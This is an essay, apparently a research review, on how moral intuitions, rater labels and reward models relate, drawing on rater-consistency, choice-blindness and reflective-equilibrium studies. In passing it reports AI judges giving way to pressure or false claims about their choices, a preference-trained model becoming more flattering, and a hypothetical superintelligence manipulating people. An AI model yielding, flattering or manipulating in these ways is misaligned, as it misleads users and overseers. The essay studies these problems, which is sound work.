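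The second condition can fail even in a stable world. A rat whose favourite food contains a slow, undetectable poison gets a reward each time it harms itself. Greene thinks something similar happens in moral disputes between groups, because people get approval from their own side for sharing its views on abortion or capital punishment, whether or not those views are right. He therefore trusts intuitions about everyday cooperation within groups much more than intuitions about issues that divide them. Longer deliberation may not help, since a strong but misguided intuition can still outweigh everything else.

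Railton agrees with much of this. In a passage that Greene quotes, Railton compares intuition to perception and says that both provide only provisional support for a belief and will be biased if the experience that shaped them was biased. He and Greene differ mainly over how often intuitions are biased in this way. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* supports Greene's practical conclusion that philosophers who appeal to an intuition owe some reason to trust it, however sophisticated the learning that produced it.

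Greene had made a more ambitious argument in 2014, which *Brains, trains, and ethical claims* (Dale and Gawronski, 2022) sets out step by step. Greene argues that people should trust conscious reasoning more than automatic responses on unfamiliar problems, those "with which we have inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience", such as climate change or global poverty. His dual-process theory holds that rule-based verdicts are automatic and greater-good ones are reasoned, so he concludes that people should trust their greater-good verdicts more when a problem is unfamiliar.

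Dale and Gawronski dispute the assumption that each kind of moral verdict comes from one kind of process. Their objection seems right, since thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms in experiments by Ng, Luke and Gawronski. People can also apply a rule such as "never lie" slowly and deliberately.

Without that step, Greene still has a good reason to distrust automatic responses to unfamiliar problems, but not a reason to favour the greater good. Relying on reasoning can also go wrong, because people who lack experience of a problem often don't know the probabilities either, and may end up like the nurse who calculated −5.

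### Does moral life provide good feedback?

Psychologists who study experts have asked a similar question about intuition in general. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting intuitive errors, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others whose intuitions served them well. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* together in 2009, but mostly didn't. The paper concludes that skilled intuition needs a regular environment, with reliable cues to what is going on or what will happen next, and long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

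Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet these conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though they couldn't at first say how. Interviewers identified the cues by going through particular cases with them, and several of those cues were missing from the medical literature. Long-range political forecasters don't meet the conditions, and in one large study they did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

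People can learn the wrong lesson from some environments. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He tested his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and made his predictions come true. Such a person may feel very sure, but Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is an unreliable guide to whether an intuition is correct.

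They don't discuss moral judgment, and moral life only partly meets their conditions. Someone who makes a cruel joke usually sees the other person's face fall at once, and will have had thousands of chances to learn from such reactions. Tact is probably a skill in their sense, and fairness in small matters may be too.

The man deciding what to tell his father is in a much worse position to learn. He may face this choice only once, and if he keeps quiet and his father dies peacefully, he will never find out whether his father would have wanted to know. The nurse on her old ward had more practice, but the feedback she got could have misled her, as the doctor's did. Whenever she withheld bad news, the patient stayed calm and the relatives thanked her. A patient who would have wanted the news couldn't complain, because he didn't know she had withheld it.

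Moral feedback also lacks a clear standard. No event settles whether a moral verdict was wrong, whereas a chess player who blunders loses the game, and an infant either has an infection or doesn't. Blame, gratitude and regret are evidence, but they partly reflect what people already believe. Railton offers a partial solution by listing standards that very different moral theories share, including impartiality, consistency and concern for those whom an action harms or benefits. A woman who notices that she excused a friend for something she condemned in a stranger can learn from the inconsistency without first deciding which theory is true. But she has to look for this kind of feedback, whereas she can hardly miss a friend's hurt expression.

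### What if everyone did it?

People can also judge a new case by imagining what would happen if everybody acted the same way. Sydney Levine and colleagues tested this in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020). Participants read about a new fishing hook that does no harm if a few people use it but wipes out a lake's fish if many do. One person wants to use it, and nobody else is going to. Participants found it less acceptable for that person to use the hook when many others would have liked to than when few would, although the effect on the fish was the same.

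This differs from adding up expected outcomes because it deliberately values an outcome that won't occur. Suppose 20 people fish in the lake, the hook is worth +1 to each user, and more than three users would destroy the stock, a loss of 10 for each of the 20. If one person uses the hook, the total is +1, however many others are tempted. If everyone who is tempted used it, the total would be +2 with two people tempted and 20 − 200 = −180 with all 20.

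A related method is to ask what everyone concerned would agree to. A customer who walks to the front of a queue just to ask for a spoon breaks the queuing rule, but most people waiting would allow it if asked. A family could ask which practice for sharing news at a deathbed its members would accept before they knew which of them would be dying.

Neither method requires a history of rewards for the action, so both could help with unfamiliar problems. But both require a fairly accurate idea of what would happen or what people would accept. The fishing story makes this easy because it describes what happens if too many people use the hook. It is less clear how often people reason this way when they have to think of the question themselves.

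### Is a reward model like an intuition?

A scalar reward model has a good deal in common with a learned action value. Both condense many past evaluations into a number, without keeping the reasons for them. They also learn from errors in a similar way. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, each label pushes the gap between two scores in proportion to this difference:

label − P

The label is 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if the rater chose B, and P is the predicted probability of A. When P is 0.75, a label for A raises the gap by 0.25 units and a label for B lowers it by 0.75 units. In the nurse's case, the term r − Q likewise sets the direction and size of the change.

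The nurse learns from what happens to her patients, but a reward model learns only from what raters choose. If the raters all made the same mistake, nothing that later happened to the grieving man or his father would correct the scores.

We also can't tell from a single number how the reward model arrived at it. The underlying language model has trained on many accounts of bereavement, and the reward model's scores may draw on information about what tends to happen when families hide a death. Railton suggests that AI systems might learn to detect ethically relevant features through general-purpose learning, much as language systems learned grammar without programmed rules. A reward model that had learned this way would be more like the lawyer than the rat at the lever.

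Another difference is that an action value guides the person who has it, whereas a reward model's score becomes the reward from which a chatbot learns. In Greene's terms, the reward model supplies the feedback, so its errors are bad training for the chatbot. Developers usually keep the reward model fixed while the chatbot trains. The nurse's outdated value recovers after eleven patients, but a fixed reward model will keep giving a mistaken answer the same score.

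The extent of the likeness matters most for prompts that differ from the training data. Suppose the man adds that his father's will leaves the family house to the dead brother, and that his father could still change it to provide for the brother's children. If the man stays silent, the children could now lose their home. If the reward model works like a habit, it will keep favouring answer A, because raters liked gentle discretion in other deathbed cases. If it takes account of consequences, its preference for A should weaken or reverse as soon as the prompt includes the new information, without any new labels.

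To test whether a reward model responds to the facts that matter, a developer could use many pairs of prompts that differ in one important fact. The test would also need pairs that differ only in wording, to check that the model doesn't react to every change.

Greene argues that Footbridge misleads people because it resembles ordinary violence but has the opposite of the usual result. This suggests first testing a reward model on prompts that look familiar but where the usual advice would do harm, since these may be the most dangerous. With a very strange prompt, the developer has some warning that the score may depend more on the base model than on any rater. To correct a model's habit of favoring the usual advice, the developer would need labels from cases where that advice does harm. Thousands more labels from ordinary deathbed cases would probably just strengthen the habit.

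## What raters' labels record

More labels, even on well-chosen cases, help only if they record opinions the raters hold. A rater with no opinion about whether to tell a dying man that his son has died still has to choose one of the two answers. That label will look the same as one from a nurse who has thought about the question for twenty years.

### The rating task

Two public datasets show what rating work is like in practice, although their raters gave scores instead of making the usual forced choice between two answers.

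Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to chatbots, partly about their values and controversial subjects. Participants wrote an opening message, received up to four answers from different models, and scored each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. In later turns they scored two answers at a time, both from the model they had liked best. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good because they wanted people's own opinions. The whole task, including a survey, took 70 minutes on average and produced about 46 scores per person, so participants spent at most about a minute and a half on each score on average, and probably much less.

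In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people score the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). The example given for 0 was asking about today's weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was asking how to traffic children across borders. Raters placed everything else in between according to their own values, and the researchers deliberately included many borderline requests.

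### Opinions formed on the spot

Survey researchers have known for decades that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this research to reward models. They start with the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people often gave essentially unrelated answers when asked the same political question months later. An answer given without an opinion is called a non-attitude. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and offering "I don't know" as an option can change a survey's results dramatically.

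A constructed preference has slightly more basis, since it reflects whatever seemed salient when the question was asked. The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed the evidence for such preferences in 1995. People may choose one option over another and then give the rejected option a higher score, and they react differently to a 90 per cent survival rate than to a 10 per cent death rate. A rater who reads answer A's condolences first may judge both answers by their kindness, but might have judged them by their attention to the father's wishes if B had come first.

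Neither kind of label is much like perception or deliberation. A rater who perceived which answer was right should give the same verdict on a second look at the same pair, and a rater who deliberated should change the verdict only when the reasons change. But a constructed preference can change because the answers appeared in a different order.

Verdicts that waver can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that somebody who picks A 75 per cent of the time has a weak preference for A, and that a developer can reasonably train on it. They worry more about labels that reflect no underlying preference or that depend on wording and order.

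### Testing raters for consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how common such labels are by comparing the scores that the same person gave to similar items in PRISM and in PluriHarms. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 20 per cent of 683 pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36 per cent of 673 were.

Both figures probably overstate the problem. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. In most of the rest, the rater had given different scores to different answers, which is the point of the task. A check on a much larger pool of pairs found an inconsistency rate of about 55 per cent in PRISM, perhaps for the same reason.

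The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of requests, each scored by up to 100 people. In four of the pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues thought one request was more harmful than the other, so a rater who scored them differently could be right. About 106 of the 240 large differences went in the direction the researchers expected. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29 per cent of the differences exceeded 15 points and 17 per cent exceeded 30.

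That is still a lot of inconsistency if the pairs were equivalent, but a single researcher decided which ones were. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different words. The difference in wording may matter here. One version mentioned ignoring alarms and the other mentioned maximising power output, and raters on average scored the second 15 points lower.

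Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in PRISM where the same person gave conflicting scores to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. One rater scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 as a reply to "Hello". The researchers classed 57 per cent of the cases as non-attitudes and 32 per cent as constructed preferences. Most of the rest looked like careless reading, such as a high score for an answer that only repeated the prompt.

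| Subject of the exchange | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Careless or confused | Real but unsettled view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and the like | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facts | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Opinion or taste | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethics or politics | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The 57 per cent is therefore very weak evidence about moral judgment, because every non-attitude concerned a pleasantry or a fact. The figure is also partly a product of the method. The researchers classified the scores themselves, and one of their criteria was whether anybody could plausibly have a preference about the exchange. They couldn't think of one for a greeting, so conflicting scores for greetings were non-attitudes almost by definition. They also looked only at conflicting scores, so the 57 per cent isn't a share of all labels.

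Some of the conflicts may have arisen because the rater scored one of two identical answers and left the other in the middle of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the scores as coming from separate occasions, but PRISM's later turns showed two answers from one model together, and these could have been identical. Several of the published examples pair a score of exactly 50 with a much higher one.

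*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence about moral verdicts. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in traits such as life expectancy after the transplant, number of dependent children, past drinking and past crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which came up twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks, 6 to 20 per cent of answers to a repeated case differed from the person's usual answer, depending on the case. Random clicking would have produced more than 30 per cent.

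People were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less so when the features were evenly split. They were slightly less consistent on cases they took longer over, even after the researchers allowed for difficulty. Keswani and colleagues point out that some changes in people's answers may have been improvements, as people worked out what they thought, while others may have come from tiredness. They couldn't tell which from the choices alone.

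### Dropping the inconsistent raters

A developer might respond by discarding the labels of inconsistent raters. To see what difference this would make, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of that rater's scores

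A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. Raters with lower ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues report that, for 18.6 per cent of requests, dropping the less consistent raters changed whether most raters scored the request above 50.

Dropping the less consistent raters seems to have flipped the verdicts on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11 per cent, rather than 18.6 per cent. The higher figure, about 28 verdicts, apparently also includes 11 that flipped when only the less consistent raters counted. The simulation drew only five raters at a time, so some verdicts on borderline requests would probably have flipped by chance. Dropping a random half of the raters would show how many flip this way.

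The ratio compares each rater's scores with that rater's own spread. This mostly prevents people who score nearly everything as very harmful from looking consistent just because their scores hardly vary. But the ratio has a related flaw, because the dataset deliberately varies how harmful the requests within a theme are.

Suppose Carol gives five requests about privacy 90 each, while Dan gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If random sets of five scores have an average variance of 1,000 for both raters, Carol's ratio is 0 and Dan's is 0.8. Dan counts as less consistent, although he may be drawing finer distinctions. Carol's average score is also higher. People who condemn a whole topic could therefore produce the link between consistency and strictness even if nobody was careless, and a developer who dropped raters like Dan would be discarding good labels.

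Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether dropping or down-weighting inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. They make a sound case that developers should check for empty labels, but we can't tell from their numbers how many labels about moral questions are empty.

### Changing the task

Developers can also change what raters do by changing the task. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues had people compare short stretches of play in a driving game, where a vehicle collected coins and headed for a goal. One stretch might be better because it earned more points, or because it involved better driving decisions whose benefits had yet to appear. The researchers tried to steer people towards one of these standards by showing them the relevant numbers, training them, or rewording the question.

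Displaying the numbers and training both worked well, while rewording worked only in some settings. People trained in one setting failed to follow one of the standards in a new setting, possibly because the training had tired them. The game's scoring rules never changed, so people with the same goal gave different labels depending on how the researchers had set up the task. A driving game is very different from moral advice, but "Which answer is better?" is at least as ambiguous when the answers are about a dying father. It could mean which answer the rater would rather receive, which would leave the family better off, or which a chatbot ought to give.

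Raters can interpret the same question differently, and asking each of them twice won't reveal it. One rater may always take "better" to mean more comforting, while another may always take it to mean more informative, and both would pass a consistency test. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed their answers would train an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgments to teach it the norms they wanted. Those labels record a deliberate decision about what an AI should learn rather than about the case.

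### Choice blindness

People can also lose track of which option they chose. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment on choice blindness, in which participants picked the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants missed 87 per cent of these swaps at the time, and some praised features that only the rejected face had.

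Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a similar trick on moral opinions. Participants filled in a paper survey about general principles and current controversies, and the researchers then secretly reversed some of their answers. Participants didn't notice most of the reversals. 69 per cent missed at least one of two, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments before. They may still have had opinions to begin with. Some may have assumed that they had misread the statement the first time, and many people can argue for a view they don't hold. But people ought to be more likely to notice the reversal of a firm moral conviction.

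Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to chatbot ratings. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. After four of those choices, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected, and asked why it was better. Participants did not object to 91 per cent of the 200 swaps.

The swap happened after the computer had recorded the choice, so every label still showed what the participant had clicked. The 91 per cent is therefore not an error rate for labels. The explanations are also less damning than that figure. Only 21 per cent clearly described the substituted answer, while 34.5 per cent matched the answer the participant had originally picked and 35.5 per cent were too vague to classify. So in about a third of cases, the participant seems to have remembered what they liked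 and why. Nine participants never objected to a swap but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

Many of the pairs may also have been close calls, since the participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56 per cent of the time and chance would give 50. People easily forget which of two similar answers they picked, and it doesn't matter much if they do. Wu's experiment is better evidence that raters' explanations can be unreliable than that their choices can be.

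AI judges had a different weakness. Wu told fifteen models, all since superseded, that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it between 4 and 33 per cent of the time. Some relied on rereading their own explanation to catch the mistake. When Wu had DeepSeek-R1 state only its choice, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 52 per cent. When the experimenter correctly recalled a model's choice but pressed it to reconsider, the typical model gave way 91 per cent of the time.

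### How many wrong labels does it take?

To measure the effect of wrong labels, Wu also trained two small reward models on the same Anthropic dataset after flipping a random share of the labels. For the smaller model, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16 per cent of labels were wrong; for the larger one, it halved at about 33 per cent.

Pairwise accuracy, the share of new pairs in which a reward model scores the preferred answer higher, fell only slightly. For the smaller model it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20 per cent and 4.5 points with 30 per cent. A developer who checked only accuracy might not notice a problem.

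The Bradley-Terry formula explains much of this difference. If 75 of 100 raters prefer answer A and a random 20 per cent of all labels then flip, A keeps about 65. The gap between the answers' scores falls from 1.10 to 0.62, but A still scores higher. When a developer trains a chatbot against the scores, smaller gaps give relatively more weight to the penalty for changing the chatbot, but the developer can reduce the penalty to compensate.

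Mistakes that all go the same way are much more dangerous. Suppose 60 of 100 raters would choose answer B on reflection, but 20 of those 60 click on A because of its warm opening. A then gets 60 labels and the higher score. The share of wrong labels is the same as in the previous example, but here they reverse the ranking.

Wu found that it also matters which pairs are mislabelled. Flipping the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30 per cent with the largest gaps left most of it intact. This is worrying for moral questions, since people in the kidney study changed their answers most often when the considerations were evenly balanced.

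### Where averaging works

Many labels compare answers that clearly differ in quality, and the usual method works well for these. If one answer tells the grieving man to cheer up, nearly every rater will reject it immediately and would still reject it after an hour's thought. Individual mistakes then mostly cancel out. If each rater has an 80 per cent chance of picking the better answer, and their mistakes are independent, the majority of five raters will be right 94 per cent of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when the difference is clear.

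Labels can also contain lasting information about more contested subjects. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the original PRISM participants after two years and had them talk to several chatbots without knowing which was which. The participants preferred a model trained on everybody's pooled PRISM scores to the same model without that training. This is strong evidence against the idea that most PRISM scores were meaningless. But the training also made the model wordier, more flattering and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. People may have a stable liking for flattery and still not endorse it on reflection.

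Averaging helps less when people disagree, because a majority verdict hides the size of the minority. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared AI models with commenters on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. For each of 1,618 dilemmas, they asked each model for as many verdicts as the commenters had given. When nearly all the commenters agreed, the models' verdicts split in similar proportions. When the commenters were almost evenly divided, their share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the models' by about 30 percentage points, even with the best method, which pooled several models. The models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

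A model could produce this pattern without having learned much about any particular dilemma. If it output "acceptable" 90 per cent of the time whatever the story, it would be 5 points off when 95 per cent of people chose "acceptable", but 40 points off when people were evenly split. Russo and colleagues didn't test whether the labels used in training caused the pattern. Still, their results show that a model can agree with people on easy cases and misrepresent their views on hard ones, so a high average agreement score is weak evidence of agreement on hard cases.

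Choosing between the two answers about the father is one of those hard cases. A rater with thirty more pairs left may click on A because its first line sounds kind, and might have clicked on B if B had come first. This rater has neither seen that silence is right nor thought it through, so the label records a passing reaction to the answers' wording and order.

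## Which verdict should count, and how to collect it

The rater clicked on answer A at work but preferred answer B by evening, so a developer who knew about both verdicts would have to choose one. Extra time changes verdicts little on average, and people can waver without learning anything. The evening verdict therefore isn't necessarily better, though most people would probably pick it because the rater had thought for longer. The best-known account of what makes some moral verdicts more trustworthy than others is in the philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

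### Considered judgments

Rawls thought moral theory should start from what he called considered judgments, the verdicts people reach under good conditions. Knight describes those conditions in *Reflective Equilibrium*. The person must be able to judge well, which includes being reasonably well informed. They must be in a fit state to judge, not frightened or upset. They must also want the right answer, which is harder if they stand to gain or lose from the verdict.

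The man with the dying father is poorly placed to judge because he has just lost his brother and may be dreading the conversation. The rater is calmer and has no stake in the family, but has read each answer only once and may be paid per label. By evening, the rater has had time to think and no longer has a queue of pairs to finish. But none of Rawls's conditions requires a slow verdict, so the experienced hospice nurse could judge in ten seconds and still meet them.

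Rawls also suggested leaving out hesitant judgments, but this suggestion is more doubtful. Knight imagines someone with far-right commitments who feels a faint, unconfident pull towards equality. Excluding hesitant judgments would remove the ones most likely to change that person's mind. The rater's first doubts about answer A were hesitant too, so a developer who kept only confident labels would never see them.

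Calm, informed and well-meaning people can still be confidently wrong, so Rawls treated considered judgments as a starting point.

### Reflective equilibrium

The next step is to look for principles that would explain a person's considered judgments and extend them to new cases. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, the person revises whichever seems less credible, and continues until the principles and judgments agree. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

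Suppose the rater starts with four judgments and tries out three principles.

| Judgment | "Spare dying people pain" | "Tell people the truth about their own lives" | "Withhold only what the person would not want to know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man may keep quiet about his brother | fits | conflicts | depends on the father |
| A doctor may not hide a diagnosis from a patient who asks | conflicts | fits | fits |
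| Nobody needs to tell the father that someone scratched his car | fits | conflicts | fits |
| Nobody should press bad news on a patient who has asked not to hear any | fits | conflicts | fits |

The doctor's case counts against sparing dying people pain at all costs, and the cases of the car and the unwilling patient count against always telling the truth. The remaining principle fits three of the judgments, but it doesn't allow the man to keep quiet without first considering what his father would want. If the rater finds this principle convincing, they will give up their original verdict and prefer answer B, which helps the man consider his father's wishes.

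This is a modest version of the procedure. In what Rawls called narrow reflective equilibrium, people fit principles to their initial judgments and change only a few of them. In wide reflective equilibrium, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and any relevant scientific findings. The rater might read about how dying patients react to bad news, or consider whether hiding something from someone can wrong them if they never find out.

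Training a reward model is a little like narrow reflective equilibrium, because the fitted scores override verdicts that don't match them. But nobody tells raters which verdicts were overridden or asks whether they accept the change. Knight explains that in reflective equilibrium, a principle has no influence until the person accepts it, however elegant it is.

### Endorsement and better information

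Christine Korsgaard puts even more weight on the person's own acceptance. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that people can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. If they can still accept the impulse after examining it, they have a reason. This test, called reflective endorsement, can support a quick verdict as easily as a slow one. The rater might realise that answer A appealed because it let them avoid an upsetting thought, and reject that as a reason. Or they might trace the appeal to tenderness towards a dying man and stand by it.

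Another approach is to consider what a person would want if they knew more. In an example from Railton (1986), a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse. If he knew this, he would want himself to drink clear fluids instead. Philosophers use the term "idealised values" for the values someone would have if they were fully informed and reasoned well. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, include idealised preferences among the things developers might align AI systems with.

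Lonnie's case is easy because he wants to feel better throughout and is only mistaken about how. A rater who knew everything about the father might still have to weigh his peace against his chance to mourn. It's also unclear how becoming fully informed would change someone, since a person who had vividly imagined ten thousand deathbeds might become wiser about them or just numb. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that our hypothetical selves can't tell us what to value unless we choose to let them. That seems right when different ways of learning more would leave someone with different values. The rater who changed their mind because of the father's question about the phone doesn't have this problem, since the information they had missed was already in the message.

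### The order in which people reflect

If reflection is to give a verdict authority, the verdict shouldn't depend on which case a person considered first. Philosophers ought to do well on this test, because comparing cases is part of their work. Cushman and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel have tested them twice.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of hypothetical cases affected philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers later accepted. 62 per cent endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing the cases in one order, and 46 per cent after seeing them in the other.

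The follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), did more to encourage reflection. Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and one other case on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. The other case involved either pushing a man in front of a runaway boxcar or dropping him in front of it with a lever. Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They typically spent 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the rest.

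The table shows how many people gave both cases the same rating.

| Group and cases | Switch came first | Switch came second |
|---|---|---|
| All participants, pushing and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| All participants, dropping and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Ethics professors, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

Being a philosopher didn't detectably reduce the order effect. Neither did being told to reflect, claiming expertise on these very problems, or claiming to have already had a stable opinion about them. Ethics professors seem to have done worse than other philosophers, but the comparison included only 99 of them and the difference could be chance. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, later studies have confirmed that order affects philosophers.

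Reflection changed some verdicts. People who had to reflect were less likely to rate the two cases the same (39 per cent, compared with 54 per cent of the others), and they judged pushing and dropping more harshly. But the order of the cases still affected their verdicts.

An order effect could be reasonable in people who have never seen these cases. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man to his death may look at Switch and notice the worker on the side track for the first time. This explanation is much less convincing for philosophers, 77 per cent of whom already knew about both trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect.

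The effect was also uneven. The average rating of pushing the man barely changed, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second, while Switch went from 3.2 (slightly good) to 4.2 (slightly bad). The effect on principles didn't reappear, as 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed double effect after seeing Switch first and 62 per cent after seeing it second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had too few participants in the conditions closest to their earlier study to tell which result was right. Some verdicts and principles may well be stable enough to rely on, but a person can't tell which ones just by feeling sure of them.

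A developer can find out by varying the order of the cases. In the example above, half the raters could start with the doctor who hides a diagnosis and the other half with the scratched car. If both groups end up preferring B, the order probably didn't produce the result. If the doctor group prefers B and the car group prefers A, the developer has two considered verdicts and no obvious way to choose between them.

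### Where reflection starts and stops

Reflective equilibrium also has no natural end. Ideally, people would consider every plausible principle and every relevant argument, but Rawls doubted that anyone could. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry on reflective equilibrium, the process stops when people are no longer inclined to revise anything. That could happen because their views fit together well, or because they are tired. The rater preferred B by evening, but might have gone back to A after talking to a friend whose father had died in distress.

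A person who starts with bad judgments may end up with a neat set of principles that justify them. In the lecture *Against Reflective Equilibrium?*, Butterfill turns this worry into a dilemma, using Greene's claim that quick judgments are unreliable in unfamiliar situations. People who include their quick judgments about unfamiliar situations start from judgments they aren't justified in trusting, but people who include only those about familiar situations aren't justified in extending them to unfamiliar ones.

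The dilemma seems too strong, because people can have reasons to extend a judgment. If a rater knows why hiding a diagnosis is usually wrong, they can check whether the same reason applies to hiding a death. Wide reflective equilibrium also lets people consider evidence, including Greene's, about which of their judgments are reliable. But the dilemma still counts against simply fitting a principle to whatever verdicts people already have, which is roughly what a reward model does when it scores a kind of case that raters never saw.

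Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, objects to reflective equilibrium for a different reason. DiGiovanni prefers the view that a moral principle is justified by its own plausibility once people fully understand it. Verdicts about cases can suggest principles and expose confusions, but matching them doesn't make a principle any more justified. A rater who took this view would ask whether "people are entitled to news of their own children" is plausible, and wouldn't count its agreement with their feeling about the father in its favor. This prevents a bad verdict from lending support to a principle, but a principle can also seem plausible only because nobody has yet thought of the case that refutes it. For example, "Tell people the truth about their own lives" may seem plausible to someone who hasn't considered a patient who has asked not to hear any more.

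### Values that evolution gave us

A more radical doubt applies to quick and considered verdicts alike. Dale and Saad introduce it with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone once slipped you a pill that makes people believe this. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection worked like the pill, giving people values that helped their ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

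Greene has used one of these arguments against rule-based verdicts, and other writers have used them against selfishness or the desire for retribution. In the most ambitious version, the conclusion is that all our values are mistaken beyond repair. If so, Dale and Saad point out, we couldn't make a sensible guess about which values AI should have. Telling an AI system to follow "the true moral theory" wouldn't help, because that instruction expresses one of our values too. They add that even an unsound argument of this kind could matter, since it might persuade an AI system to abandon its values.

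Debunking arguments don't clearly favour considered verdicts over quick ones. Evolution presumably shaped both the urge to protect a dying parent from pain and a father's need to know what has become of his son. A rater who discounts the first because it evolved should also discount the second, unless there is another reason to think one is more misleading. Narrow debunking arguments can supply such a reason. If people flinch from giving bad news mainly because it is unpleasant for them, that is evidence against trusting answer A's appeal, which the rater can weigh like any other evidence.

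### Should AI reflect the way people do?

No matter whose verdicts go into the training data, AI systems will also have to extend human concepts to situations that no rater considered. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith argues that this is much of what philosophers do when they move back and forth between cases and principles. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

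Carlsmith suspects that there may be no objectively correct way to extend some moral concepts. For example, whether existing morality permits medical experiments on pigs might depend on how people happen to refine those concepts. We could still care a great deal that AI systems refine them our way. He expects advanced AI to be able to do this, and worries more about whether it will be inclined to.

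But he doesn't think AI has to get all of moral philosophy right. People get by despite constant philosophical mistakes, and an AI system that is unsure can often just ask. He makes an exception for a few concepts, above all manipulation. A superintelligent system that was slightly wrong about what counts as manipulation could do lasting damage, partly because the people it manipulated might not realise.

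In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI and philosophy, says he thinks it understates the difficulty. He points out that people disagree so much about philosophy, and about how to do it, that much of their philosophy must be wrong. An AI developer can impose one philosophical tradition on everyone else without their consent, or have AI somehow reproduce all of them, including their mistakes. Dai finds both options, and any compromise between them, unacceptable. DiGiovanni, commenting on the same essay, says it might be a mistake to make reflective equilibrium part of the definition of human-like philosophy, though Carlsmith had written only that philosophers typically work that way.

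Dai's dilemma is less severe for a chatbot giving advice than for an AI system that might shape the whole future. The chatbot can help the man think about his father in whatever way he finds convincing, whether that involves principles, scripture or asking his aunt. It doesn't have to decide which is the best way to reach moral conclusions. A reward model for the chatbot's answers is harder to keep neutral, because a rater who values scripture and one who values principles may reward different kinds of help.

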